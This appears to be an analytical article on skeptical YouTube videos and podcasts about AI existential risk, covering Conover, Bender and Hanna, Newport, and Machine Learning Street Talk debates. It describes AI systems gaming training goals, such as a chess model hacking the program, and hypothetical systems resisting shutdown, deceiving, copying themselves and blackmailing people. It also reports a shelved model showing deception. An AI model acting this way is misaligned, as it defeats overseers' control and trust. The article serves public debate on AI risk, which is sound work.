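# Skeptical and Debunking YouTube Videos on AI Existential Risk

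## The claims in dispute and the channels that dispute them

Existential risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. Some prominent AI researchers take that chance seriously, and a few think catastrophe is almost certain. Since 2023, many YouTubers have argued that the warnings are hype, marketing, or a distraction from harm AI is already causing. They include the comedian Adam Conover, the programmer behind the channel Internet of Bugs, and physicists and machine learning researchers. Critics often call the view "AI doom" and people who hold it "doomers", and they usually mean the terms disparagingly.

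In the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, well-known scientists and company heads asked the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that if anybody builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) with anything like current methods, every person on Earth will die. A skeptic can easily rebut the book's certainty without refuting the statement.

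### The argument in four steps

Safety researchers break the argument for AI existential risk into different steps. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has six premises, and *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has five claims. The argument depends mainly on four steps.

1. AI may come to exceed humans. The brain has to fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire a few hundred times a second at most; computer chips cycle roughly ten million times faster. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that combine three properties. They beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they model the world well enough to represent what power would gain them. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build such things. Some writers add an "intelligence explosion",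 in which an AI improves itself faster and faster, but Carlsmith's version does not lean on it.

2. Training does not reliably install the intended goals. Engineers do not write goals into a modern AI. They start with billions of random numbers and let an automated process nudge each one towards outputs that score well, and a system can score well for the wrong reasons. 80,000 Hours gives the case of a model that, told to win at chess, hacked the program to declare checkmate. Another system, after training on a simple video-game race, had learned to chase a coin that always lay along the route, and it lost races when the coin lay elsewhere. The book's analogy, in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food. What it produced was a liking for sweetness, and people went on to invent sucralose,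 which has no energy in it at all.

3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. A machine that is off cannot finish its task, whatever the task is, and money and computing power help with nearly everything. Malice does not come into it: people clear orangutans' forests because they have uses for the land. Nor does "goal" have to mean an inner wish. 80,000 Hours points out that it makes sense to speak of a self-driving car's goal of reaching its destination, so long as this helps to predict what the car will do.

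4. A more capable system could then prevail. It might behave well until it was strong enough not to, and meanwhile copy itself, earn money, pay or blackmail people, and break into the computers that run infrastructure. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread.

The argument needs every one of these steps to hold, which favours the skeptic because the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with about 41 percent for the whole. Carlsmith applied this method to the six premises and got roughly 5 percent by 2070, then raised the figure to more than 10 percent in 2022. A video that shows a step is uncertain lowers the final probability, but to make it too small to worry about, the video has to give a positive reason to think that one of the steps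 fails.

People in the field differ widely on "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures of zero for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, about 50 percent for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and almost 100 percent for Yudkowsky. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned roughly 10 to 25 percent while continuing to build AI. Signing the 2023 statement is a poor guide to what a person believes. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and then wrote, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war.

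For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The least worried respondents also knew least about safety research. But worried people have more reason to read up on the subject, and only about one in ten of those Field emailed replied, so the survey doesn't establish that ignorance explains the skepticism. The abstract's claim that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence also looks wrong, because the paper's own table implies that at least 37 percent knew a little about it.

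### Four kinds of skeptic

Capability skeptics say that AI is too weak. On KQED's podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, the linguist Emily Bender explained that a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, works out which bits of words tend to go together. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna call it a "synthetic text extruding machine". If it can never become more than that, the argument stops at step one. A milder form of this skepticism postpones step one without refuting it. Benjamin Riley, himself a skeptic, sorted the movement into camps in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* and found that most of its cognitive scientists doubt that bigger language models will reach human-level intelligence, though many expect progress by other means.

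A second group holds that the warnings serve the companies. Serazio (2026) makes a current version of this marketing argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that investors want to hear that they are paying for the most powerful technology in history, and that a machine able to end civilization must also be able to handle routine tasks such as email. The journalist Kat Tenbarge and the technology critic Paris Marx made similar arguments in September 2026, in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) and *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026). A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors.

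In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of doom had caused the investment boom. They suggest that ChatGPT set off both the spending and the worry, and add that tobacco and energy executives usually played down their products' dangers. Some AI executives may still find the warnings useful. Serazio grants that the risk can be real even if the warnings are effective advertising, so their advertising value doesn't affect any of the four steps.

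Other critics put present harms first. Hanna told KQED that p(doom) is the wrong question to ask when people are using AI to make fake pornography and to select targets in war. Someone can hold this view about priorities without deciding whether superintelligence is possible, but it does seem to require a low estimate of the risk. A person who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying within a decade would have trouble ranking that below anything else. These critics rarely state their own estimate.

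The remaining skeptics accept that AI is or will be powerful but reject predictions of doom. Riley puts the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in this group, saying they think AI can do both good and harm and want governments to regulate it like other technologies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mostly belongs here too. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he expects superintelligence eventually, but complains that nobody has properly explained how a clever machine with a motive would manage to kill every human. Others trust that people could switch an AI off, or point out that it would depend on people for electricity and chips.

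Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would by definition out-plan and out-persuade the people trying to stop it, and would have copied itself elsewhere before anyone reached the plug. That follows if one grants the definition. But Marcus questions how much intelligence alone would help in a war, or against a power grid run by hostile humans, and a definition can't settle that. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a partial answer by analogy with chess, where nobody can predict a strong engine's moves but anybody can predict that it will win. Chess, however, gives both sides equal forces and a full view of the board.

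The off switch is more plausible before anyone has built a dangerous system, but people would still have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

Capability skeptics and people who expect powerful AI can contradict each other, even when both reassure viewers. The skeptics say that machines can't really reason and never will by current methods, while the others say that AI is becoming formidable but institutions will cope. If an AI agent did a week of expert work unaided, that would be evidence against the skeptics' view and would match what the others expected. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, Casey Newton crudely divided people into those who think AI is "fake" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and Riley objected that few skeptics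 fit the first description. The two positions are compatible when they concern different systems. Marcus, for example, can consistently call language models limited and expect superintelligence from something else later.

Speakers combine these kinds of argument. In a single episode, Bender and Hanna called language models text extruders, described doom as another sort of AI hype and put present harms first. Calling AI weak is consistent with saying that it does damage now, since a bad exam-marking program harms students if schools trust it. It is harder to reconcile calling AI feeble with dismissing doom on the grounds that people will keep such a powerful tool under control.

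### How a response finds viewers, and four questions to ask of it

Many of these videos respond to somebody else's video, book or interview, which their viewers may not have seen. YouTube says that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or searches do. Its system compares a person's habits with those of similar viewers, so somebody who likes tennis may get jazz videos because other tennis fans watch them. YouTube's help page describes this pattern as "viewers of video A also watched video B". YouTube can therefore recommend a physics channel's rebuttal of a doom video to somebody who regularly watches the channel for the physics. That viewer may never come across the doom video and may know it only from the physicist's summary.

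Rebecca Lewis, Alice Marwick and William Clyde Partin studied 15 response videos by political creators and found that the makers cast themselves as defenders of enlightened debate and their targets as irrational and immoral. The sample was small and the study was about harassment, not AI, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is among science channels. YouTube also has fuller accounts of the argument. The staff of AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, made a video about the book because they wanted, at least once, to go through a whole argument that people could lose control of AI. YouTube's recommendations determine whether it reaches people who have watched only the rebuttals.

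It therefore matters a great deal whether a video disputes a claim that safety researchers hold. A video that mocks the idea that a chatbot will turn evil doesn't address their argument, because step three doesn't require malice and step one concerns systems more capable than people. A subtler mistake is to treat everyone who worries about AI as certain of extinction. That describes Yudkowsky, but not Carlsmith, whose estimate is a little over 10 percent.

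Small errors in how a video reports its evidence tend to favor the speaker's case. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Tenbarge wrote that Coxon had reportedly spent about six weeks there, or a few months at most. Marcus, who also has no patience with doom talk, complained of false accounts of Coxon's time at the company and pointed out that Coxon had also spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. A viewer who heard only about the six weeks would think Coxon was a newcomer.

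Viewers can also ask whether a video answers the argument or only attacks the motives of the people who make it. Coxon's motives or Anthropic's share price can be a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they can't show that training installs the right goals. A review of the book in Lawfare addresses the argument itself, calling the book's thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to align an AI (get it to pursue the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one.

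The last question is whether the video's claims have held up since it was made. Statements about what AI can't do become outdated quickly, and so do reassurances. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it. The test applies to warnings too. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is not far off. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many readers would live to see whether the premises came true. The lack of such a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for either side, because the argument is about systems more capable than today's.

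## Adam Conover and the charge that AI doom is marketing

The comedian Adam Conover posted his 25-minute video essay "A.I. is B.S." in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Most of the passages Harrison Dupré quotes from it in *Video Brutally Takes Down the AI Hype Wave* concern companies and their investors. Conover grants that artificial intelligence is a real field of computer science that has made major strides. He criticizes "the marketing term AI", a label he says companies put on barely functional products to raise their share price.

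Conover argues that profit isn't enough for a technology company because investors want to believe it owns something disruptive enough to take over a whole industry. So companies promise to use AI for programming, customer service and therapy, and he imagines an insurer whose AI billing department refuses to pay for its AI therapist. His examples also include Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which, like other chatbots, he considers glorified autocorrect.

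Conover discusses AI takeover briefly. He says the hype has made people worry that a superintelligence is just around the corner, and he calls that worry a "tech bro fantasy" designed to distract them from companies that lie about broken products and steal people's work. His evidence that the worry is unfounded is that the products are bad. That has some force against anyone who expected superintelligence within months of April 2023, but much less against people whose argument is about later, more capable systems.

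Conover's other claim is that somebody designed the fear, but his theory of hype doesn't fully support it. The theory explains why a company would say that its AI therapist works, but not why it would say that its AI might kill the patient. To explain that, he needs Serazio's additional point that investors take danger as a sign of power.

Conover's view of chatbots has aged badly. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a skeptical essay from the same spring, describes how the YouTuber Tom Scott, who had doubted that chatbots were much practical use, typed in a short description of some code he needed and got it in seconds, though he had to clean it up. By June 2026, even Cal Newport, a Georgetown computer scientist who can't stand the AI companies' rhetoric, was crediting language models with "prodigious fluency" in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling*,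 though he added that most people outside software and parts of mathematics still don't need them.

Conover has returned to the subject several times on his interview podcast, Factually!. In October 2024 he interviewed the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*. Its description attributes the hype to marketing and says the episode will cover cases in which the supposed AI was really low-paid human workers. In *The ACTUAL Danger of A.I. with Gary Marcus*, he had Marcus go through both short-term and long-term risks. Narayanan and Kapoor returned in March 2026 for *Debunking AI’s “Existential Risk” with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, a 77-minute episode on extinction and job losses. Its description calls the usual answers about the existential threat "completely hypothetical".

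These guests don't think AI is B.S., though. Kapoor told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, with effects that will unfold over decades. Electricity changed almost everything, but Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea of a sudden superintelligence. The 2023 video and the 2026 episode therefore give viewers two quite different reasons not to worry. Conover's guests in all three episodes doubt the doom scenarios. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Narayanan argued with the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher and former OpenAI forecaster who takes those scenarios seriously.

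### Heckling Bernie Sanders

Political podcasters picked up the theme quickly. It Could Happen Here released *The AI Con* in June 2023, with a description calling popular AI news stories "nearly all lies". Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have stuck with the theme longest, on their show Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. It is named after Mystery Science Theater 3000, a television series whose characters talk over bad films. The show streams live on Twitch and is also available as a podcast, with video versions on PeerTube, so it closely resembles the YouTube videos. The mockery is deliberate, and they explained why they think it works in 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*.

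*Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) responds to a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had just hosted when the episode was made in May 2026. Bender and Hanna and their guest Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, play clips of the panel and stop to argue or groan. The format is fairer than it sounds, because the audience hears the other side speak. In the clips, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, explains why a clever enough machine would resist being switched off whatever its goal, and the AI researcher David Krueger explains that people who worry about losing control have autonomous agents in mind, not chatbots.

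Maréchal objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons. She says that bombs exist and nobody talks as if they decide anything, whereas this panel put all the agency in an imaginary machine and excused the people who build and sell it. She is right that the builders are responsible, but that doesn't make their product controllable, just as an engineer's responsibility for a bad dam doesn't stop the valley from flooding. Bender adds that nuclear treaties bind governments to limit their own actions, while an AI treaty would have them limit private firms. That is a real difference, though the Montreal Protocol did much the same for makers of ozone-destroying chemicals.

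Tegmark points out that the smartest species at the zoo is not the one in the cages. Hanna doubts that intelligence can be measured so simply, or that it is what leads one species to dominate another. She suggests that humans may just like caging things. Bender adds that viruses and bacteria can wipe us out too. This weakens the zoo argument, because it shows that something can be dangerous without being intelligent. It's an odd point for her side to make, though, because safety researchers have been saying that an AI, like a bacterium, could kill without consciousness or malice.

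Elsewhere, the show responds to claims the panel didn't make. Maréchal says Sanders believes AI will become conscious, "super sentient" and wise. In the clips, Sanders talks about machines smarter than people and about losing control of them, but he doesn't mention consciousness. Maréchal also says there is an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the whole idea is cuckoo, but most respondents to Field's survey thought researchers should be concerned about the risks.

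Bender and Hanna's best-known argument is that doomers and boosters are two sides of one coin. Bender told KQED that both groups say AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will kill us or solve all our problems. The word "inevitable" doesn't fit this panel, because Sanders wants a pause and an international treaty, which would make no sense if nothing could stop the technology. *What to Fear with AI* (2026), a sympathetic post on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, accepts their argument only "up to a point". The blogger isn't afraid of sentient machines either, but thinks people should believe the industry when it says it intends to put millions out of work.

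Hanna supports the coin argument by saying that many doomers work in the industry. AI 2027 is a scenario with two endings, one of which kills everybody, and Hanna told KQED in 2025 that its lead author "works at OpenAI". This was wrong, because the lead author, Kokotajlo, is a critic of OpenAI who had left the company by the time of the Undark debate in 2024.

The show's case depends on the prediction that superintelligence will never arrive. Krueger says he would be surprised if it took 20 years, and Bender jokes that she would be too, since she thinks "it's never gonna happen". Maréchal agrees that a takeover would be bad if it were possible, so their disagreement with Sanders is about what machines can become. In support of their view, Hanna and Bender argue that AI benchmarks are poor measures of real work and that the test questions may have been in the training data. This is a good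 reason to distrust benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that superintelligence will never arrive.

### Doom as a sales pitch

Newport's version of the marketing argument is hard to dismiss. He uses "doom trolling" to mean AI companies' habit of telling their own customers that the product may cause devastation. This habit could benefit the companies in several ways. Investors worry less about this year's revenue if the company may be building the most powerful tool ever. Top engineers in San Francisco often think in these terms already, so talking this way helps to hire them. It may also help the companies with regulation.

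Talk of AI doom can serve as marketing even if nobody is lying. Suppose some founders sincerely expect AI to transform or destroy the world, while others expect it to be a useful office product. If investors prefer the first group, those founders will get the funding and publicity, and the public will hear a lot about doom without anyone having planned it as marketing. Conover's charge that such talk is "designed to distract" is stronger than this argument requires.

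A fair amount of evidence supports the charge. Bender told KQED that people have used the term "artificial intelligence" to raise money since John McCarthy coined it in 1955, first from research funders, then from the US military and now from venture capitalists. Newport's best example is about jobs. By his account, AI executives kept saying through the autumn and winter that white-collar work was about to disappear. Then Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares to the public. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had been wrong about jobs, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he had only meant parts of jobs. The companies then put more emphasis on self-improving superintelligence. The timing is suspicious, though new evidence might have changed the executives' minds.

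Newport's other example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first described as too dangerous to release. The company held meetings about it at the White House and with reporters, then released it about six weeks later with added guardrails. Newport thinks that Mythos was not a revolutionary advance in finding software flaws and that Anthropic escalated its rhetoric. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives some reason to doubt the first claim. Its December 2026 report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* describes later models that went much further, but Mythos Preview was the first to beat the institute's small test network, in April. That result doesn't show how big the advance was, but it does suggest that Anthropic had something to worry about.

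Skeptics often bring up GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI hesitated to release in 2019. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini went to a meeting about it on Google's behalf, meaning to argue that such caution was unreasonable. Carlini, in *machines of ruthless efficiency*, says that this was basically correct, since GPT-2 did no damage to anyone. But Carlini now calls it being right for the wrong reasons. GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about what its successors could do were the ones with a point. (Carlini joined Anthropic in 2025, which a follower of the marketing argument will want to know.)

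### Older than the companies, and sometimes expensive

The warnings are older than the businesses that supposedly profit from them. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* traces them to overlapping subcultures of the early 2000s that tried to apply hyper-rational thinking to improving the world. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the web forum where much of the discussion took place, in 2009. Tegmark told the Sanders panel that Steve Omohundro's argument about machines resisting shutdown is almost twenty years old, and that he had been "screaming into the void" since at least 2014. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, so the companies can't have invented the fear to sell chatbots, though they may well have amplified it.

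Newport doesn't think this history supports the fear. He says these circles came to take superintelligence on faith, whereas a biologist equally sure that we would soon bring back dinosaurs would have to explain how. The marketing argument holds that executives are faking the fear, which conflicts with Newport's complaint that they feel it far too strongly. He ends up closer to the second view. The explanation for doom trolling he finds most convincing is that people in Silicon Valley simply talk like this, and the fact that they have terrified the whole country suggests to him that there was never a clever plan.

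Even Maréchal says something similar. She complains that people in Washington are committed to the "polite fiction that nobody actually believes this stuff", and she wants them to understand that powerful people do. She had also asked around about what had happened to Sanders, and learned only that at some point he became convinced. Marketing might explain why he heard the idea so often, but it can't explain why a senator who has no AI product to sell and has spent his career attacking large companies would believe it.

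The companies' actions also bear on the marketing charge. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

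This would be strange advertising, since few businesses want to buy an assistant that deceives them, and a company can't charge for a model it doesn't release. Still, OpenAI's losses were limited. The pause lasted eleven days, announcing it made OpenAI look responsible, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The episode is decent evidence that the company takes some dangers seriously, but weaker evidence about extinction, because a firm could shelve a deceptive model for purely commercial reasons.

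Staff also seem frightened. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer think it is safe to release their strongest internal models, and that some want training to stop. Landymore, in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*, described the same fear among scientists at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, but asked whether they were seriously reckoning with the risks. These reports make it hard to believe that the fear is only a pose. A cynic could call "our secret models are too powerful to release" the best advertisement yet, but it would be odd for an employee with a stake in the company to call for a halt to training just for effect. The reports don't show that the fear is correct, since people who work together can easily frighten one another.

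### What a motive can tell you

Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a certain kind of AI is dangerous, and then the company that makes it issues a warning. If the company would have issued the warning whether or not the AI was dangerous, because warnings sell, you should stay at 10 percent. If it is twice as likely to warn about a dangerous system as about a safe one, your odds should double to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. Evidence of a commercial motive can bring your estimate back down as far as 10 percent, but no lower.

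If companies tend to hide real dangers and advertise imaginary ones, then a loud warning is reassuring. Tobacco companies did play down the harm from cigarettes, but their customers were already dying, and admitting it meant lawsuits. An AI company that warns about a future catastrophe is not yet confessing to anything. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit the pattern either, since its reported faults were in a model that already existed.

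In Freethink's *Technology expert tells us why the AI “doomer” narrative is all wrong*, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz says that asking who benefits from fear of AI is not a conspiracy theory, and he names the big technology companies. The question is fair, and people should also ask who benefits from reassurance. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, has published an essay calling AI "far from a risk that we should fear". Conover has a Patreon, and Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, but these financial interests don't make them wrong about Bing Chat.

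Motive matters most when a claim rests on somebody's word. Outsiders can check Omohundro's argument about shutdown for flaws, regardless of who repeats it or what they earn. They can't inspect an unreleased model, so when Anthropic says that Mythos is too dangerous to release, its interest in saying so is a good reason to wait for independent tests. The same goes for boasts. When Krueger told the Sanders panel in May that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code, Hanna called it "bullshit" and asked for evidence, which was reasonable at the time. In October, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that the company had put the figure in a securities filing, where a false statement can lead to legal action.

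## Machine learning channels that judge and host the doom debate

People who work in machine learning can check the technical claims in the doom argument, so their verdicts should be worth more than guesses about anyone's motives. Tim Scarfe, who has a doctorate, runs Machine Learning Street Talk and promises viewers the main ideas in AI "with the hype surgically removed". Keith Duggar appears regularly on the channel, which had 273 episodes by November 2026. Scarfe has reviewed other people's debates about extinction and hosted his own.

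### Scarfe and Foster mark the Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that it doesn't. Each side included a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, which Bengio and LeCun had shared with Geoffrey Hinton.

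Scarfe then went through the panelists' arguments with David Foster, who wrote a textbook on generative AI. According to the summary on Machine Learning Street Talk, they strongly disagreed with Tegmark, who they thought had spoken of AI's unparalleled "blast radius" without giving a credible mechanism for human extinction. They thought Bengio had no evidence that machines would necessarily come to want to preserve themselves. They also criticized LeCun for reassuring people without explaining what current systems lack. Mitchell, who called the whole scenario speculation, was the only panelist they viewed favorably.

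The complaint about the mechanism is fair. Safety researchers have a list of ways an AI might gain power, such as copying itself or blackmailing people, and an audience voting on extinction ought to hear it. But Scarfe and Foster conclude that nobody showed "today's AI" to be an existential threat, and the motion wasn't about today's AI. Bengio was worried about systems perhaps five to 20 years away. Scarfe and Foster grant that machines will pass human intelligence and question only how and when, so they need a reason to expect the later systems to be safe. They point out that AI still lacks a body and emotions, but a machine could design a virus or talk people into things without either.

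The two skeptics on stage also disagreed with each other. Karl von Wendt (2023) tabulated the four debaters' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. He admits to a heavy bias towards Bengio and Tegmark. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible and that people would keep it docile. Mitchell thought AI would stay below human level for a long time. Von Wendt suspects this disagreement helped the skeptics, because LeCun looked moderate next to Mitchell.

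### A swing of three points, or four, or six

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organizers had to collect the final votes by email. Von Wendt didn't know how many people had replied. The first result was 61 percent support, which the organizers later corrected to 64. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for the skeptics, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gave them four points, a difference that rounding could explain. Von Wendt counted the raised hands visible behind the stage in the video and got almost a tie.

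A few days later Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that doesn't follow from a three-point swing. If one person in ten on each side had switched, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, leaving it with 63.6 percent. The skeptics would have won by about the same margin, even though a tenth of the audience had changed their minds and both sides had been equally persuasive. Before-and-after voting favors whichever side starts out unpopular. A writer at Econlib, who had just won a debate under these rules, complained that someone defending a position with no initial supporters cannot lose.

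It is better to compare each person's answers before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports such a comparison for 89 people who heard Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, at Harvard that March. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development causes extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent. But people who choose to hear Soares are not representative of the public.

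### Connor Leahy against three opponents

Machine Learning Street Talk billed Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, as the world's second-most famous AI doomer. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the channel paired him with three people who disagreed with him for quite different reasons.

The first was the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, in June 2023. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary, Bach expected that AGI may spread into every part of the world, including human minds and bodies, and considered global control of it unrealistic. He also doubted that anyone could write down "human values" for a machine to follow, because individuals determine their own. Leahy thought people had more control over the future and could look for priorities most humans share. He worried that even a modestly superhuman AI could upset the existing order. Both hoped that humans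 and AGI would live together, and they differed mainly on how much anyone can steer towards that future.

George Hotz, a programmer known for breaking the iPhone's security, debated Leahy in August 2023. Hotz expects AI to overtake humans gradually and sees no reason why it would stop there. He fears that one person or small group will own it and treat everyone else as a farmer treats chickens, so he wants many competing AIs in many hands. Leahy answered that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, and that a system built to optimize something may start seeking power without being asked to. Hotz replied that plenty of people want power and never get it.

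The third opponent was Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, from February 2024, Verdon defended growth and competition against central control, and Leahy argued for regulation. The video runs nearly three hours. The chapter on AI began almost an hour into the debate, after they had discussed leaded gasoline, a hypothetical way to destroy the universe and the possibility of dangerous aliens, and they spent five minutes on it before moving on to war.

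At this length, viewers can find out what a speaker fears. Hotz doesn't expect AI to fizzle out, but viewers wouldn't learn that from a short clip of him disagreeing with a doomer. The debates did little, however, to test whether training gives a system the goals its makers intend. Bach's doubt about human values concerns whose goals to choose. Safety researchers have an earlier problem, because agreeing on goals doesn't help if engineers can't reliably install any. Hotz called alignment a political challenge and wasn't worried about the technical side, yet his best defense against other people's AIs was to have an aligned one of his own.

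Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, had a similar complaint about Hotz's debate with Yudkowsky on another podcast the same month. Miessler wanted the speakers to find one disagreement, address it and decide whether they had resolved it before starting the next. Scarfe's channel did work with the Society Library, a group that maps arguments, to chart the Verdon debate. The map may help people who study it, but it couldn't keep the speakers on the subject.

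### Three ways to justify a number

Scarfe and Foster had complained that the Munk panelists offered possibilities instead of "probabilities grounded in evidence". A year later their channel, Machine Learning Street Talk, interviewed Sayash Kapoor, who thinks there are no such probabilities. In *How seriously should we take AI X-risk?* (2024), Kapoor spent about 12 minutes on the argument of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), an essay he had just published with his Princeton colleague.

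Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than the title suggests. They object to a government limiting people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of AI models, based on an extinction probability that it can't justify to those people. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They think there are only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that all three fail here.

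People usually estimate risks from past frequencies. An insurer works out what a driver is likely to cost from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the answer by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these gives the odds that somebody will build a superintelligence or that people will lose control of it.

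The second way is to model the process, which works for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and nuclear test data to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI starts with a guess at how much computing a human brain does and assumes AGI would need about as much. Both assumptions are shaky, and even if they were sound, they wouldn't show whether people could control AGI.

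That leaves expert judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that have worked well in geopolitics, spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid participants for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation that anybody might come up with.

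Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records, which normally help show whom to trust, don't work for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the second forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, a floor of *ε* lowers the average score by about *ε*². Luck moves the average over *N* questions by about √(0.1/*N*). For the difference to exceed the effect of luck, *N* has to be around 1/*ε*⁴, which for a floor of 1 percent is a hundred million questions.

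The hundred million figure depends heavily on the setup, in which the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly not about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1 percent, about a thousand questions would be enough to identify the forecaster with the floor 19 times out of 20. But a good record on a thousand assorted rare events wouldn't show that the skill carries over to predicting an AI takeover. The objection to track records therefore rests on the first problem, that no other event is similar enough.

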